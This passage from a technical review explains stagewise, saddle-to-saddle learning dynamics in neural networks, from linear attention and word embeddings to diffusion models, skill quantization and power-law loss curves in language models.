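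$$\hat y = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot \beta)(q_i \cdot x_q), \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n .$$

With whitened inputs and a long prompt, $\beta$ is close to $w$. The model then predicts correctly if the matrices $v_i k_i q_i^\top$ add up to the identity. Each head supplies a rank-one matrix, so the model needs at least one head per input dimension.

According to Zhang and colleagues, their earlier 2025 paper with Aaditya Singh showed that such a model moves from saddle to saddle. That paper did not explain why the plateaus remain when all the relevant strengths are equal, or what adding more heads does. The growth of individual heads explains both.

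Suppose that a head already points along one input direction and that its three weights all have size $c$. With whitened inputs, it follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c^2(1 - c^3) .$$

This is the equation for a mode of strength 1 in a three-layer linear network, and near zero it becomes $dv/dt = v^2$. If two heads for different directions start at 0.01 and 0.007, they reach half strength at about $t = 99$ and $t = 142$. Each drop in the loss takes only about 2 units of time, so a long plateau separates the two drops even though the directions are equally important. In a two-layer linear network with the same starting weights, two modes of strength 1 would reach half strength at 4.6 and 5.0 and rise together.

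The order need not follow the strengths either. If the input variance in the second head's direction rises from 1 to 1.1, the pull on that head at the start becomes 21 per cent stronger, but the head still reaches half strength only at about $t = 117$. The weaker direction is learned first because its head started larger.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with simulations. In a model with ten heads, given two-dimensional inputs and 32 examples in the prompt, one head had large weights during the intermediate plateau and two had them at the end. Making the strengths equal shortened the plateaus but did not remove them. In a linear network, equal strengths left only the initial plateau. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together, but adding units to a linear network had little effect.

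The later stages can disappear if each head has a single trainable matrix instead of separate key and query vectors. One head can then solve the whole task, and the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with a single output, whose inputs are products of entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), this model has two sets of points with zero gradient, and the loss drops when training moves from one to the other. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) also notes that merged and separate weights can lead to markedly different training paths.

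The starting weights can also make attention behave more like an aligned linear network. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a case in which the directions of the key and query matrices stay fixed, so training changes only how strongly the model weighs each principal component of the data.

### Gradual rank increase in simplified transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, stack softmax attention layers and fully connected layers. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) prove a result that covers all the stages of learning in a simplified transformer. They train only the attention weights and require every attention matrix to be diagonal.

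A head has four matrices. The key and query matrices determine how much attention each position pays to the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. When they are diagonal, the model depends only on products $u_i v_i$, where one factor comes from a key or value matrix and the other from the matching query or output matrix. Training follows

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = v_i\, g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = u_i\, g_i ,$$

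where $g_i$ is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. This resembles the two-layer mode equation, but here $g_i$ can depend on all the other products in a nonlinear way.

Near a saddle, each $g_i$ is almost constant, so small weights grow or shrink exponentially. If the weights start at size $\alpha$, the first pair becomes large after a time of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$. The loss then falls quickly and the model settles near another saddle, where every $g_i$ has a new value. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.001$ and two products have $g$ values of 2 and 1. The first pair becomes large at about $t = 3.5$, when the weights of the second have grown to about 0.03. If the move to the new saddle halves the second product's $g$ to 0.5, its weights need another 6.9 units of time to become large, instead of 3.5. The initial gradients therefore don't determine when later stages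 happen, and a product with no gradient at first could even overtake one that had a gradient from the start.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that at most one new product becomes large in each stage, so either the key–query matrix product or the value–output matrix product of one head gains at most one rank. The proof makes three assumptions about the training path: no two products become large at the same moment, each saddle is a strict minimum for the weights already in use, and small disturbances don't change where a drop ends. The researchers checked the last two in simulations of a single attention head.

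The equations also show that a value–output product must grow before the key–query product. A head whose value and output weights are zero adds nothing to the model, whatever its keys and queries do, so the gradient on the key–query product is zero at the origin. Other analyses of small starting weights find a similar delay. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), keys and queries stay near their initial size $\epsilon$ while the other weights approach a rank-one structure after a time of order $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) also finds that keys and queries stay small at first, and derives a later fall in their rank under the approximation that the other weights stay fixed.

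Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover ReLU units, Adam, or losses like cross-entropy, for which the weights may grow without limit. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training language models. The researchers did observe gradual rank increase in ordinary vision and language transformers, but the proof doesn't explain those observations.

### Deeper networks and real transformers

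In simulations, Zhang and colleagues also saw stages in several deeper networks, including a linear transformer with one attention layer and two fully connected layers. They conjecture that, as with two layers, the way each unit depends on its own weights determines whether directions or units separate. It is also unclear which layer of a deep network would gain a unit at each stage.

Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers and are standard in transformers, may allow a network to become more complex by bringing more layers into use, as well as more units. In simulations of four-layer networks, those with a connection that bypassed more layers learned faster, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others left the saddle.

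Theorists have yet to prove the later stages for deep nonlinear networks, except in simplified cases such as diagonal attention. Zhang and colleagues don't know how close to a narrow network's path training must come to reach the next saddle, or whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. The evidence is weaker still for real transformers. Their attention heads specialise during training, but the connection to saddle-to-saddle dynamics is not yet fully established, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally.

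## Tests of the predicted order in trained networks

Many of the simulations described so far used data that suited the theory, such as the items that Saxe and colleagues placed at right angles to each other. Photographs and text are a harder test, because their inputs are not whitened and their modes may have similar strengths. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2019, but of different claims. In some, they calculate from the data which direction a network should learn first, and in a few they also predict how long each direction should take. In the weakest, they check only whether a network's early function is simpler than its later one, which many theories would predict. The expected result also depends on the starting weights, because the theory predicts separate stages from small weights but only an order in wide networks with ordinary weights.

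### Image embeddings that grow one dimension at a time

The clearest stages in large networks appear in self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that give the network two versions of each image, such as two random crops. The network outputs a vector, called an embedding, for each version. The loss is low when the two versions of an image have similar embeddings and the embeddings of different images vary.

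One such method, Barlow Twins, pushes the matrix of correlations between the two sets of embeddings towards the identity. For a network with a single weight matrix $W$, Simon and colleagues simplify the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \| W \Gamma W^\top - I \|_F^2 ,$$

where $\Gamma$ records how the features of one crop vary with those of the other. From an aligned start, a direction of $\Gamma$ with eigenvalue $\gamma$ contributes a correlation $c$ that follows

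$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 8\gamma\, c\,(1 - c).$$

This is the logistic equation again, although the network has only one layer. The matrix $W$ appears twice in the loss, so small weights slow their own growth, just as two small layers slow each other's. Simon and colleagues point out that the stages here come from the loss, not from depth. Every direction with positive $\gamma$ ends at $c = 1$ and lowers the loss by 1, so $\gamma$ affects the timing of each drop but not its size.

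As with two layers, smaller starting weights separate the steps more clearly. If two directions have $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ and both correlations start at $10^{-6}$, the correlations reach 0.5 at times 1.73 and 3.45. If they start at 0.01 instead, the second reaches 0.1 at time 0.60, just after the first reaches 0.5.

Simon and colleagues first tested the theory on a linear model with ten embedding dimensions and starting weights near $10^{-7}$, trained on two 20×20 crops of each of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The loss and the correlations closely followed the predicted steps. They then trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on the STL-10 images with Barlow Twins and two related methods, SimCLR and VICReg. With small starting weights and a small learning rate, all three methods produced clear steps in both the hidden layers and the embeddings.

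They also repeated the experiments with standard weights and learning rates. The embedding dimensions started at different sizes, but still separated into a low band and a high band, with few in between, and moved from the low band to the high one during training. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, the dimensions seemed to move up a few at a time. Stages therefore appeared without shrinking the weights, though they were less sharp. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

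The ResNet experiments provide less evidence about the order. Under the theory, predicting which direction a nonlinear network learns first requires the network's neural tangent kernel, and the kernel at the start of training gave poor predictions. Simon and colleagues had more success with the kernel measured after training. They used it to calculate what the 50-dimensional embeddings should contain, and the prediction captured a little over half of the space that the real embeddings spanned. This is well above chance, but a kernel measured after training can't be used to forecast that training. The comparison also tests what the network has learned by the end, not the order in which it learned it.

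### Word embeddings learned topic by topic

For word embeddings, the order can be calculated before training starts. The method word2vec gives each word a vector, and trains the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have a large inner product. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small weights. (James Simon worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.)

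Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ occurs, as a share of all words, and $P_{ij}$ the share of nearby word pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$. If words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. With a suitable weighting of the pairs, Karkada and colleagues prove that the approximate loss is, up to constants, the squared distance between $WW^\top$ and the target matrix

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{2\,(P_{ij} - P_iP_j)}{P_{ij} + P_iP_j}.$$

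An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It always stays between −2 and 2. When all pairs have equal weight, word2vec's target is instead the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$. For a pair that occurs together a hundred times less often than chance, the logarithm is −4.6 and $M^\star_{ij}$ is −1.96. For pairs that never occur together, the logarithm is minus infinity. According to Karkada and colleagues, these large negative values make a least-squares fit to the logarithms use too much of its capacity on rare pairs, which gives worse embeddings.

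The training problem is now a two-layer matrix factorisation with a known target. A direction with strength $s$ in $M^\star$ follows a logistic curve and becomes large after a time of about $\ln(s/m_0)/s$. The formula assumes very small starting weights, but it doesn't require aligned weights or any special condition on the text.

Karkada and colleagues trained the approximate model and word2vec on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The directions grew in a qualitatively similar way in both models. In the approximate model, the loss fell in steps, and each step added one dimension to the embeddings. The strongest directions corresponded to recognisable topics. The two models' final embeddings performed similarly on standard tests, such as completing the analogy "man is to woman as king is to ...".

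This is better evidence for the order than the ResNet experiments, because the target comes from word counts alone, but it depends on the weighting. Each word enters the model as a vector with a single 1, so the inputs are at right angles, as they were for the canary and the salmon. Unlike those items, words differ enormously in frequency, so the inputs are not whitened. Karkada and colleagues chose a weighting that removes this difference by making frequent words and pairs count for less.

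Without weighting, the initial pull on a pair of words is proportional to $P_{ij} - P_iP_j$. If two common words each make up 1 per cent of the text and occur together 10 per cent more often than chance, the pull on them is about $10^{-5}$. If two rare words each occur once in 100,000 words and occur together a hundred times more often than chance, the pull is about $10^{-8}$. This is a thousand times weaker, even though the rare pair's entry in $M^\star$ is 1.96 and the common pair's is only 0.10. Word frequency could therefore change which topics a model learns first.

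Word2vec reduces this effect by randomly skipping frequent words, and Karkada and colleagues argue that their weighting approximates this skipping and other details of word2vec. For most other weightings, they cannot say which directions the model ends up with or how it trains. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which weighting even removes the stages. In a simplified model that predicts the next word, changing the weights in a squared loss makes the model learn all its modes at the same time.

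### Principal components in image classifiers

In Hacohen and Weinshall's theory of wide linear networks, the variance of the inputs alone sets the speed of learning. They tested the theory on photographs in experiments from 2021, using common settings such as cross-entropy loss, SGD and Glorot initialization, which scales random weights to the sizes of the layers.

Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten linear networks with five layers of weights to tell cats from dogs. At several points in training, they multiplied each network's matrices together and compared the product with the best linear classifier, one principal component at a time. The networks approached the best classifier, and agreed with each other, first along the high-variance components. The low-variance components often need larger weights, so they might have been learned later only because those weights take longer to reach.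 The order remained after Hacohen and Weinshall corrected for this. Their theory predicts exponential convergence in this case, so the result supports an order of learning without plateaus.

For nonlinear classifiers, which have no such matrix, Hacohen and Weinshall used a different test. They trained 100 convolutional networks on images of five kinds of small mammal and tested them on images reduced to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell, while with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising. The networks therefore seem to have relied on the strongest components early and on the others later.

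Individual images showed a similar pattern. For each photograph of a cat or a dog, Hacohen and Weinshall found how many components a linear classifier needed to classify it correctly. The convolutional networks learned images that needed more components later, with a correlation of −0.93 between the number of components and how early an image was learned. Linear and nonlinear networks also learned images in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85.

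The strongest components of photographs are mostly smooth, coarse patterns, which convolutional networks might learn early for reasons unrelated to variance. The whitening test, which removed the order in linear networks, helps to separate this possible explanation of the results from the effect of variance. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, whitening had much less effect on the agreement between separately trained networks in the order they learned CIFAR-10 images. But for the 20 per cent of images that the networks learned fastest, agreement fell by about half. Variance therefore explains part of the order in these networks, mainly at the beginning, though this is uncertain because whitening also amplifies faint detail and noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

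Hacohen and Weinshall also looked at a rival explanation, that networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. If so, networks should first learn the images surrounded by others of the same class. Among the small mammals, with closeness measured in pixels, the share of an image's neighbours from its own class had a correlation of 0.46 with how early networks learned it. This correlation disappeared on a larger set of images from ImageNet. When closeness was measured in the trained network's representation instead, the correlation was strong on all the data sets, at 0.85 for the small mammals. Since that representation only forms during training, Hacohen and Weinshall concluded that the preference for slowly varying functions may matter more in later stages than at the start.

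### Diffusion models

A later test used diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, the model receives images with added noise and has to output the originals. Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved this problem for linear models in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*.

For a linear model, the target's input directions in this task always coincide with principal components, as the exact solutions require. Let $q$ be the variance of the clean images along one component, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The input variance along this component is $d = q + \sigma^2$, and the best linear model multiplies the component by

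$$s = \frac{q}{q + \sigma^2}.$$

It keeps components that are much stronger than the noise and suppresses those that are much weaker.

Learning speed depends on $d\,s$, which equals $q$, in a two-layer network and on $d$ in a single layer. Take two components with variances 4 and 0.4, and noise of variance 1. Starting from small weights, a two-layer network learns the first component ten times as fast as the second. A single layer learns it only 3.6 times as fast, because the noise adds the same amount to both input variances.

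Wang and Pehlevan also worked out how the generated images change during training. They measured when the variance of the generated images along each component passes the geometric mean of its initial and target values. In both the one-layer and the two-layer model, this time is roughly proportional to $1/q$, so a component with a tenth of the variance should take about ten times as long. They suggest this may be why diffusion models often get small details wrong, such as finger joints, if training stops early.

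The timing law held well when tested in deep networks that violated most of its assumptions. These networks had fully connected layers, nonlinear units, connections that skip layers, and ordinary starting weights. On artificial Gaussian data with 256 dimensions, the learning time was proportional to $q^{-1.08}$. With 512 dimensions, the exponent was −1.05 for components whose variance had to grow and −1.13 for those whose variance had to shrink.

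The prediction held only in part on real images. For photographs of faces reduced to 32×32 pixels, the exponents were −0.48 for growing components and −0.35 for shrinking ones. A component with a tenth of the variance therefore took about 3 times as long to learn if it was growing and 2.2 times as long if it was shrinking, rather than the predicted 10 times. The order was still clear, and three other image data sets gave similar results. However, only 57 components were growing and 2,914 were shrinking, so most of the measured order concerns how the model removes excess variance. Wang and Pehlevan left out components that started within a factor of two of their target, because the learning times of those components were unreliable.

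Along each component, the variance of the generated images followed an S-shaped curve. The one-layer model also predicts S-shaped curves here, so they are not evidence that depth slowed the start of learning, as they might be in a classifier. These experiments support an order based on variance but don't show that depth causes it.

The order almost disappeared when Wang and Pehlevan switched to a convolutional U-Net, a standard architecture for generating images. On the same faces, the growing components all grew together, and the shrinking ones all shrank together somewhat later. The exponent was close to zero. Early samples from the fully connected network had shown the outline of a face, while those from the U-Net showed small coherent patches with no outline.

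They give two possible reasons. The first is that each convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image, so changing one filter alters many components of the whole image at once. In simulations of linear models with such filters, smaller patches weakened the order and sometimes reversed it. The second is width. Convolutional networks with 4 channels per layer learned more slowly and in a clearer order than those with 128, which learned the components almost simultaneously regardless of depth.

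This result limits the scope of the earlier one for convolutional classifiers but does not contradict it, because Hacohen and Weinshall measured which parts of an image a classifier used, whereas Wang and Pehlevan measured the statistics of whole generated images. A convolutional network may learn high-variance patterns within patches first and still learn the components of the full image in no particular order.

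### Simple functions before complex ones

Other studies make the broader claim that networks learn simple functions before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear classifier as the simple function and examines how much of a network's early performance it can explain. Equal accuracy would not show this, because two classifiers can each get 80 per cent of examples right but make their mistakes on different ones. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured how much the network's predictions reveal about the correct labels when the linear classifier's predictions are already known.

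On several real and synthetic tasks, a linear classifier explained almost all of the network's improvement in the first passes through the data. The network kept what it learned in this stage, even when training continued until it made no errors on the training data. These results fit the idea that nonlinear networks behave almost linearly at first, as tanh networks with small weights do. But they don't test the order in which modes are learned, because a deep linear network computes a linear function throughout training, whichever mode it learns first.

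*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), by Refinetti and colleagues, measures simplicity by statistics of the data. The simplest statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, are next, followed by statistics of three or more pixels. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), by Belrose, Pope and colleagues, Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data that matched real data more and more closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on real data.

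Belrose and colleagues reversed the design. They trained image classifiers of several architectures on real images and tested them throughout training on altered or synthetic ones. If a network relies only on means and covariances, two things should follow:

- Changing an image of one class so that its statistics match those of another should make the network assign it to the other class.
- The network should still correctly classify synthetic images that share a class's means and covariances but are otherwise as random as possible.

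Both happened early in training. In a test that mainly changed the brightness of individual pixels, the networks tended to assign the altered images to the new class between about steps 16 and 4,000, most often around step 512. For a time, the networks also largely classified the synthetic CIFAR-10 images correctly, although to a person these look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. They later lost this ability as they came to rely on more complex statistics. Hacohen and Weinshall had seen a similar rise and fall with images reduced to a few components.

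Deep linear networks can explain only the first part of this sequence. When the outputs are class labels, the correlation matrix $C$ contains the average image of each class, and this is the only information about the classes that a linear network learns from. It therefore can't distinguish two classes that have the same average image and differ only in how their pixels vary together. Learning class-specific covariances requires a nonlinear network. Belrose and colleagues expand the loss in powers of the input to argue that networks should learn simpler statistics first. At the start of training, coefficients get rapidly smaller at higher powers, and training later increases the coefficients of those higher powers. This argument supports the predicted order but doesn't prove it.

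Belrose and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia, a family of language models. For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences. The researchers tested the models on random text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs in Pythia's training data. The loss on this text first fell and then rose, as it had for image classifiers. Later it fell again, to a lower level than before, which the researchers attribute to the models learning to use patterns in the preceding text.

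The frequency of tokens and sequences could explain much of this order without saddle points. Every token in the training text helps estimate single-token frequencies, but most specific sequences are rare. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so even a program that only counted tokens and pairs would estimate the single-token frequencies accurately long before the pair frequencies. The result therefore supports a general preference for simple statistics, but not the specific mechanism of deep linear networks.

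### Noisy labels and the choice of optimizer

Networks usually take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Hacohen and Weinshall's explanation is that real labels are often related to high-variance components of the images, which networks learn faster. To fit random labels, a network has to use the low-variance components, which it learns more slowly. In their experiments, linear networks with two layers of weights learned shuffled labels more slowly than real ones, but learned both equally fast when the images were whitened, which gives all components the same variance.

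This result also helps to distinguish the two theories of order. When the inputs are whitened and the images outnumber the input dimensions, shuffling the labels weakens the modes of the target, so a two-layer network that starts from small weights would learn more slowly. A wide network that starts from weights of ordinary size would learn at the same speed as before, because its speed depends only on the input variance. If the training sets did contain more images than input dimensions, the equal speeds favour the theory for wide networks.

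Convolutional networks gave similar results. Hacohen and Weinshall made data sets in which only the first 10, 50 or 500 principal components determined the label. The networks learned faster when the label depended on fewer, stronger components. It made little difference whether these labels came from the real classes or from shuffled ones.

The optimizer could change the order more fundamentally. In the mode equation, a strong mode grows faster because its gradient is larger. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes much of this advantage. In the extreme case, every weight moves at the same constant speed until its mode reaches the target. In an aligned two-layer network where each mode has its own pair of weights, every mode's learned strength is then $t^2$ until it reaches its target. Modes of strength 1, 2 and 4 grow together and reach their targets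 at times 1, 1.41 and 2, so the weakest finishes first.

In an ordinary network each weight contributes to many modes, so Adam would not reverse the order so neatly. There is little direct evidence on how much Adam changes the order. It would be useful to train the same network on the same data with both optimizers and measure the growth of each component.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Test | Outcome | What the test cannot exclude |
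|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings gain dimensions in stages | ResNet-50 on STL-10, with small and standard starting weights (Simon and colleagues) | Clear steps from small weights, less distinct ones from standard weights, none at first with BYOL | A different order from the predicted one |
| Word embeddings gain the strongest directions of $M^\star$ first | Approximate model and word2vec on Wikipedia, with theory for very small weights (Karkada and colleagues) | Steps in the approximate model and similar growth in word2vec | A different order under other weightings of frequent words |
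| Classifiers learn high-variance components first | Linear and convolutional networks on images, with ordinary weights (Hacohen and Weinshall) | Clear order without plateaus in linear networks, partial order in convolutional ones | A preference for coarse patterns that is unrelated to variance |
| Learning time is proportional to $1/q$ | Fully connected diffusion models, with ordinary weights (Wang and Pehlevan) | Confirmed on Gaussian data; right order but weaker dependence on images | The same order without any effect of depth |
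| High-variance components come first in generated images | Convolutional U-Net on faces (Wang and Pehlevan) | Almost no order | An order within small patches, or in narrower networks |
| Early performance matches a linear classifier | Several real and synthetic tasks (Nakkiran and colleagues) | Confirmed for the first passes through the data | Any order among the linear modes |
| Simple statistics come before complex ones | Image classifiers and Pythia in ordinary training (Belrose and colleagues) | Confirmed, with the early behaviour later lost | An order that comes from item frequency |

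## Why large models can show smooth loss curves

A large language model can learn in stages even though its training loss usually falls smoothly, because the loss is a sum over everything the model is learning. In the three-mode example, each mode was twice as strong as the next. Text contains a huge number of patterns, many of them probably close in strength, so their separate plateaus and drops can add up to a smooth curve.

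### Adding up many stages

Suppose a target has strengths $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14$ and so on, and every mode of a two-layer network starts at $m_0 = 0.001$. The formulas for the half-time and the width of a drop give these times.

| Mode | Strength | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | 10–90% width | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.2 | 0.500 |
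| 2 | 1/2 | 4.02 | 6.21 | 8.41 | 4.4 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5.41 | 8.71 | 12.01 | 6.6 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 6.64 | 11.03 | 15.43 | 8.8 | 0.031 |

The half-times are about 2.5 units apart, but each drop takes longer than the one before. The third mode is 10 per cent learned before the second is half learned, and the fourth follows soon after. The loss falls at a rate of about 0.119 at $t = 4$ and 0.045 at $t = 5$. The rate rises slightly to 0.047 at $t = 5.5$, then declines. That small rise is the only visible sign of the second mode's drop, and the later modes' drops are not visible at all.

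Smaller starting weights would separate a few more stages. By the 10 and 90 per cent marks used earlier, $m_0$ must be below about 0.0003 to separate the first two modes, below about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to separate the second from the third, and below about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ to separate the tenth from the eleventh. With $m_0 = 10^{-6}$, four modes are between 10 and 90 per cent learned when the tenth mode reaches half strength, and 58 modes are in that range when the hundredth reaches half strength.

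A three-layer network could separate the tenth and eleventh modes with individual weights of about 0.02, but its loss curve would still look smooth later in training. The tenth drop would remove about a tenth of the remaining loss, and the hundredth only about a hundredth. Steps that small are hard to see on an ordinary plot, even if each one is sharp.

### A power law from separate stages

The shape of the combined curve follows from a short calculation. Let the strengths be $s_k = k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now a fixed exponent. The initial loss, $\tfrac12\sum_k k^{-2\alpha}$, is finite only if $\alpha$ is above 1/2. Mode $k$ reaches half strength after about $\ln(s_k/m_0)/(2s_k)$. If we treat the logarithm as a constant $\ell$, the number of modes learned by time $t$ is

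$$K(t) \approx \left(\frac{2t}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} .$$

The remaining loss comes from the modes after $K$:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{k>K} k^{-2\alpha} \;\approx\; \frac{K^{1-2\alpha}}{2(2\alpha-1)} \;\propto\; t^{-(2\alpha-1)/\alpha} .$$

For $\alpha = 1$ the loss halves each time the training time doubles. For $\alpha = 0.6$ the exponent is $-1/3$, so the loss halves each time the training time increases eightfold.

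The logarithm isn't quite constant, because weaker modes start closer to their targets. With $\alpha = 1$ and $m_0 = 0.001$, the hundredth mode takes only 5 times as long as the tenth to reach half strength, whereas the power law predicts 10 times. Reducing $m_0$ to $10^{-12}$ raises the ratio to 9.1. With three or more layers, the wait is proportional to $1/s_k$, with no logarithm, as long as $s_k$ is well above $m_0$, so the exponent is the same.

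*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a nonlinear two-layer network. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a sum of many units, each responding to one of a set of orthogonal directions. The $k$-th unit has strength $k^{-\alpha}$. The network learns the $k$-th direction abruptly, after a time roughly proportional to $k^{\alpha}$, while the total loss falls with the exponent derived above until the network runs out of units. The theorem covers only activation functions that produce a long initial plateau for every direction. Martin and colleagues find that in linear networks the steps merge into a continuous process when the number of modes grows with the size of the network.

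### Skills that occur with different frequencies

Language models have no list of singular values, so researchers often describe their learning in terms of skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. They also suppose that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the share of examples needing the $k$th quantum is $p_k \propto k^{-(1+\beta)}$ for some positive $\beta$. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has a remaining loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If learning quantum $k$ takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$, the remaining loss after $t$ steps is proportional to $t^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$.

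This exponent differs from the one for modes because the drops have different sizes. Learning a mode of strength $s$ takes a time of about $1/s$ and lowers the loss by $s^2/2$, whereas learning a quantum takes about $1/p$ and lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $p$. In both cases, a power law in the sizes of the drops makes the loss follow a power law in time.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each input is a string of bits with a label that identifies the task, and the network has to tell whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The three bits differ from task to task, and some tasks occur far more often than others. For each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

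*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the assumed proportionality between learning time and $1/p_k$. In its model, each skill is a ready-made function multiplied by two trainable weights. The product of those weights follows the mode equation for unwhitened inputs, with the skill's frequency $p_k$ in place of an input's variance, which gives the $1/p_k$ scaling.

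A real network also has to discover the functions. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a ReLU network learning a single skill, and this constant slowed the model down by a factor of 22. With the same constant, the model predicted when a network learning five skills would begin to learn each one. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning them, because several hidden units contribute to each skill and some of them grow slowly. In a small transformer, each skill also appeared at a time proportional to $k^{1+\beta}$.

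In another test, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much the averaging hides by training a network on 64 tasks of this kind with two relevant bits each. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task. The network usually learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When tasks shared components, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, because having learned one component could make another easier to learn.

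The evidence from real training curves is mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size, $\beta$, well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which it sets to the smaller value $\beta/(1+\beta)$. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, networks learn tasks one after another at a steady pace, which makes the two exponents equal. The paper presents equal exponents as closer to published results but does not claim that the Domino model fully describes those results.

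### Beneath the average loss of language models

Michaud and colleagues also compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell over several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. This would explain the gradual improvement, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since the loss could fall in the same way on a token that depended on no discrete skill.

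In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tracked each token's loss separately during a single training run and divided each change in that loss among directions in weight space. Each direction's share is approximately the token's gradient along that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

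The first test of this method used a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that require carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. After the split by direction, the best group reached 97 per cent. About 36 per cent of these groups had a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

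In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. But a drop along one direction is only part of the change in a token's loss, and other directions can cancel it. On Wikipedia, the tokens' ordinary losses showed no sudden changes except very early in training. The method therefore finds sudden changes in components of the loss, which may not be sudden changes in what the model can do. It also needs frequent checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), which take a lot of storage for large models.

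Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead measured the shape of the loss surface around the current weights. Nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss fill some volume, and the local learning coefficient describes how quickly that volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. With one weight and loss $w^2$, the volume around zero is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. With loss $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the coefficient is 1/4. A lower coefficient means the weights can vary in more ways without affecting the loss.

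They estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and used its plateaus as boundaries to divide training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow another, and in the second it learned common longer sequences. During the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Training runs from other random initializations gave similar divisions.

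The boundaries match changes in behaviour, which suggests that they are meaningful but doesn't show that the model was passing saddle points. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues estimated it at weights that were still changing. Where the boundaries fall also depends on how much they smoothed the curve.

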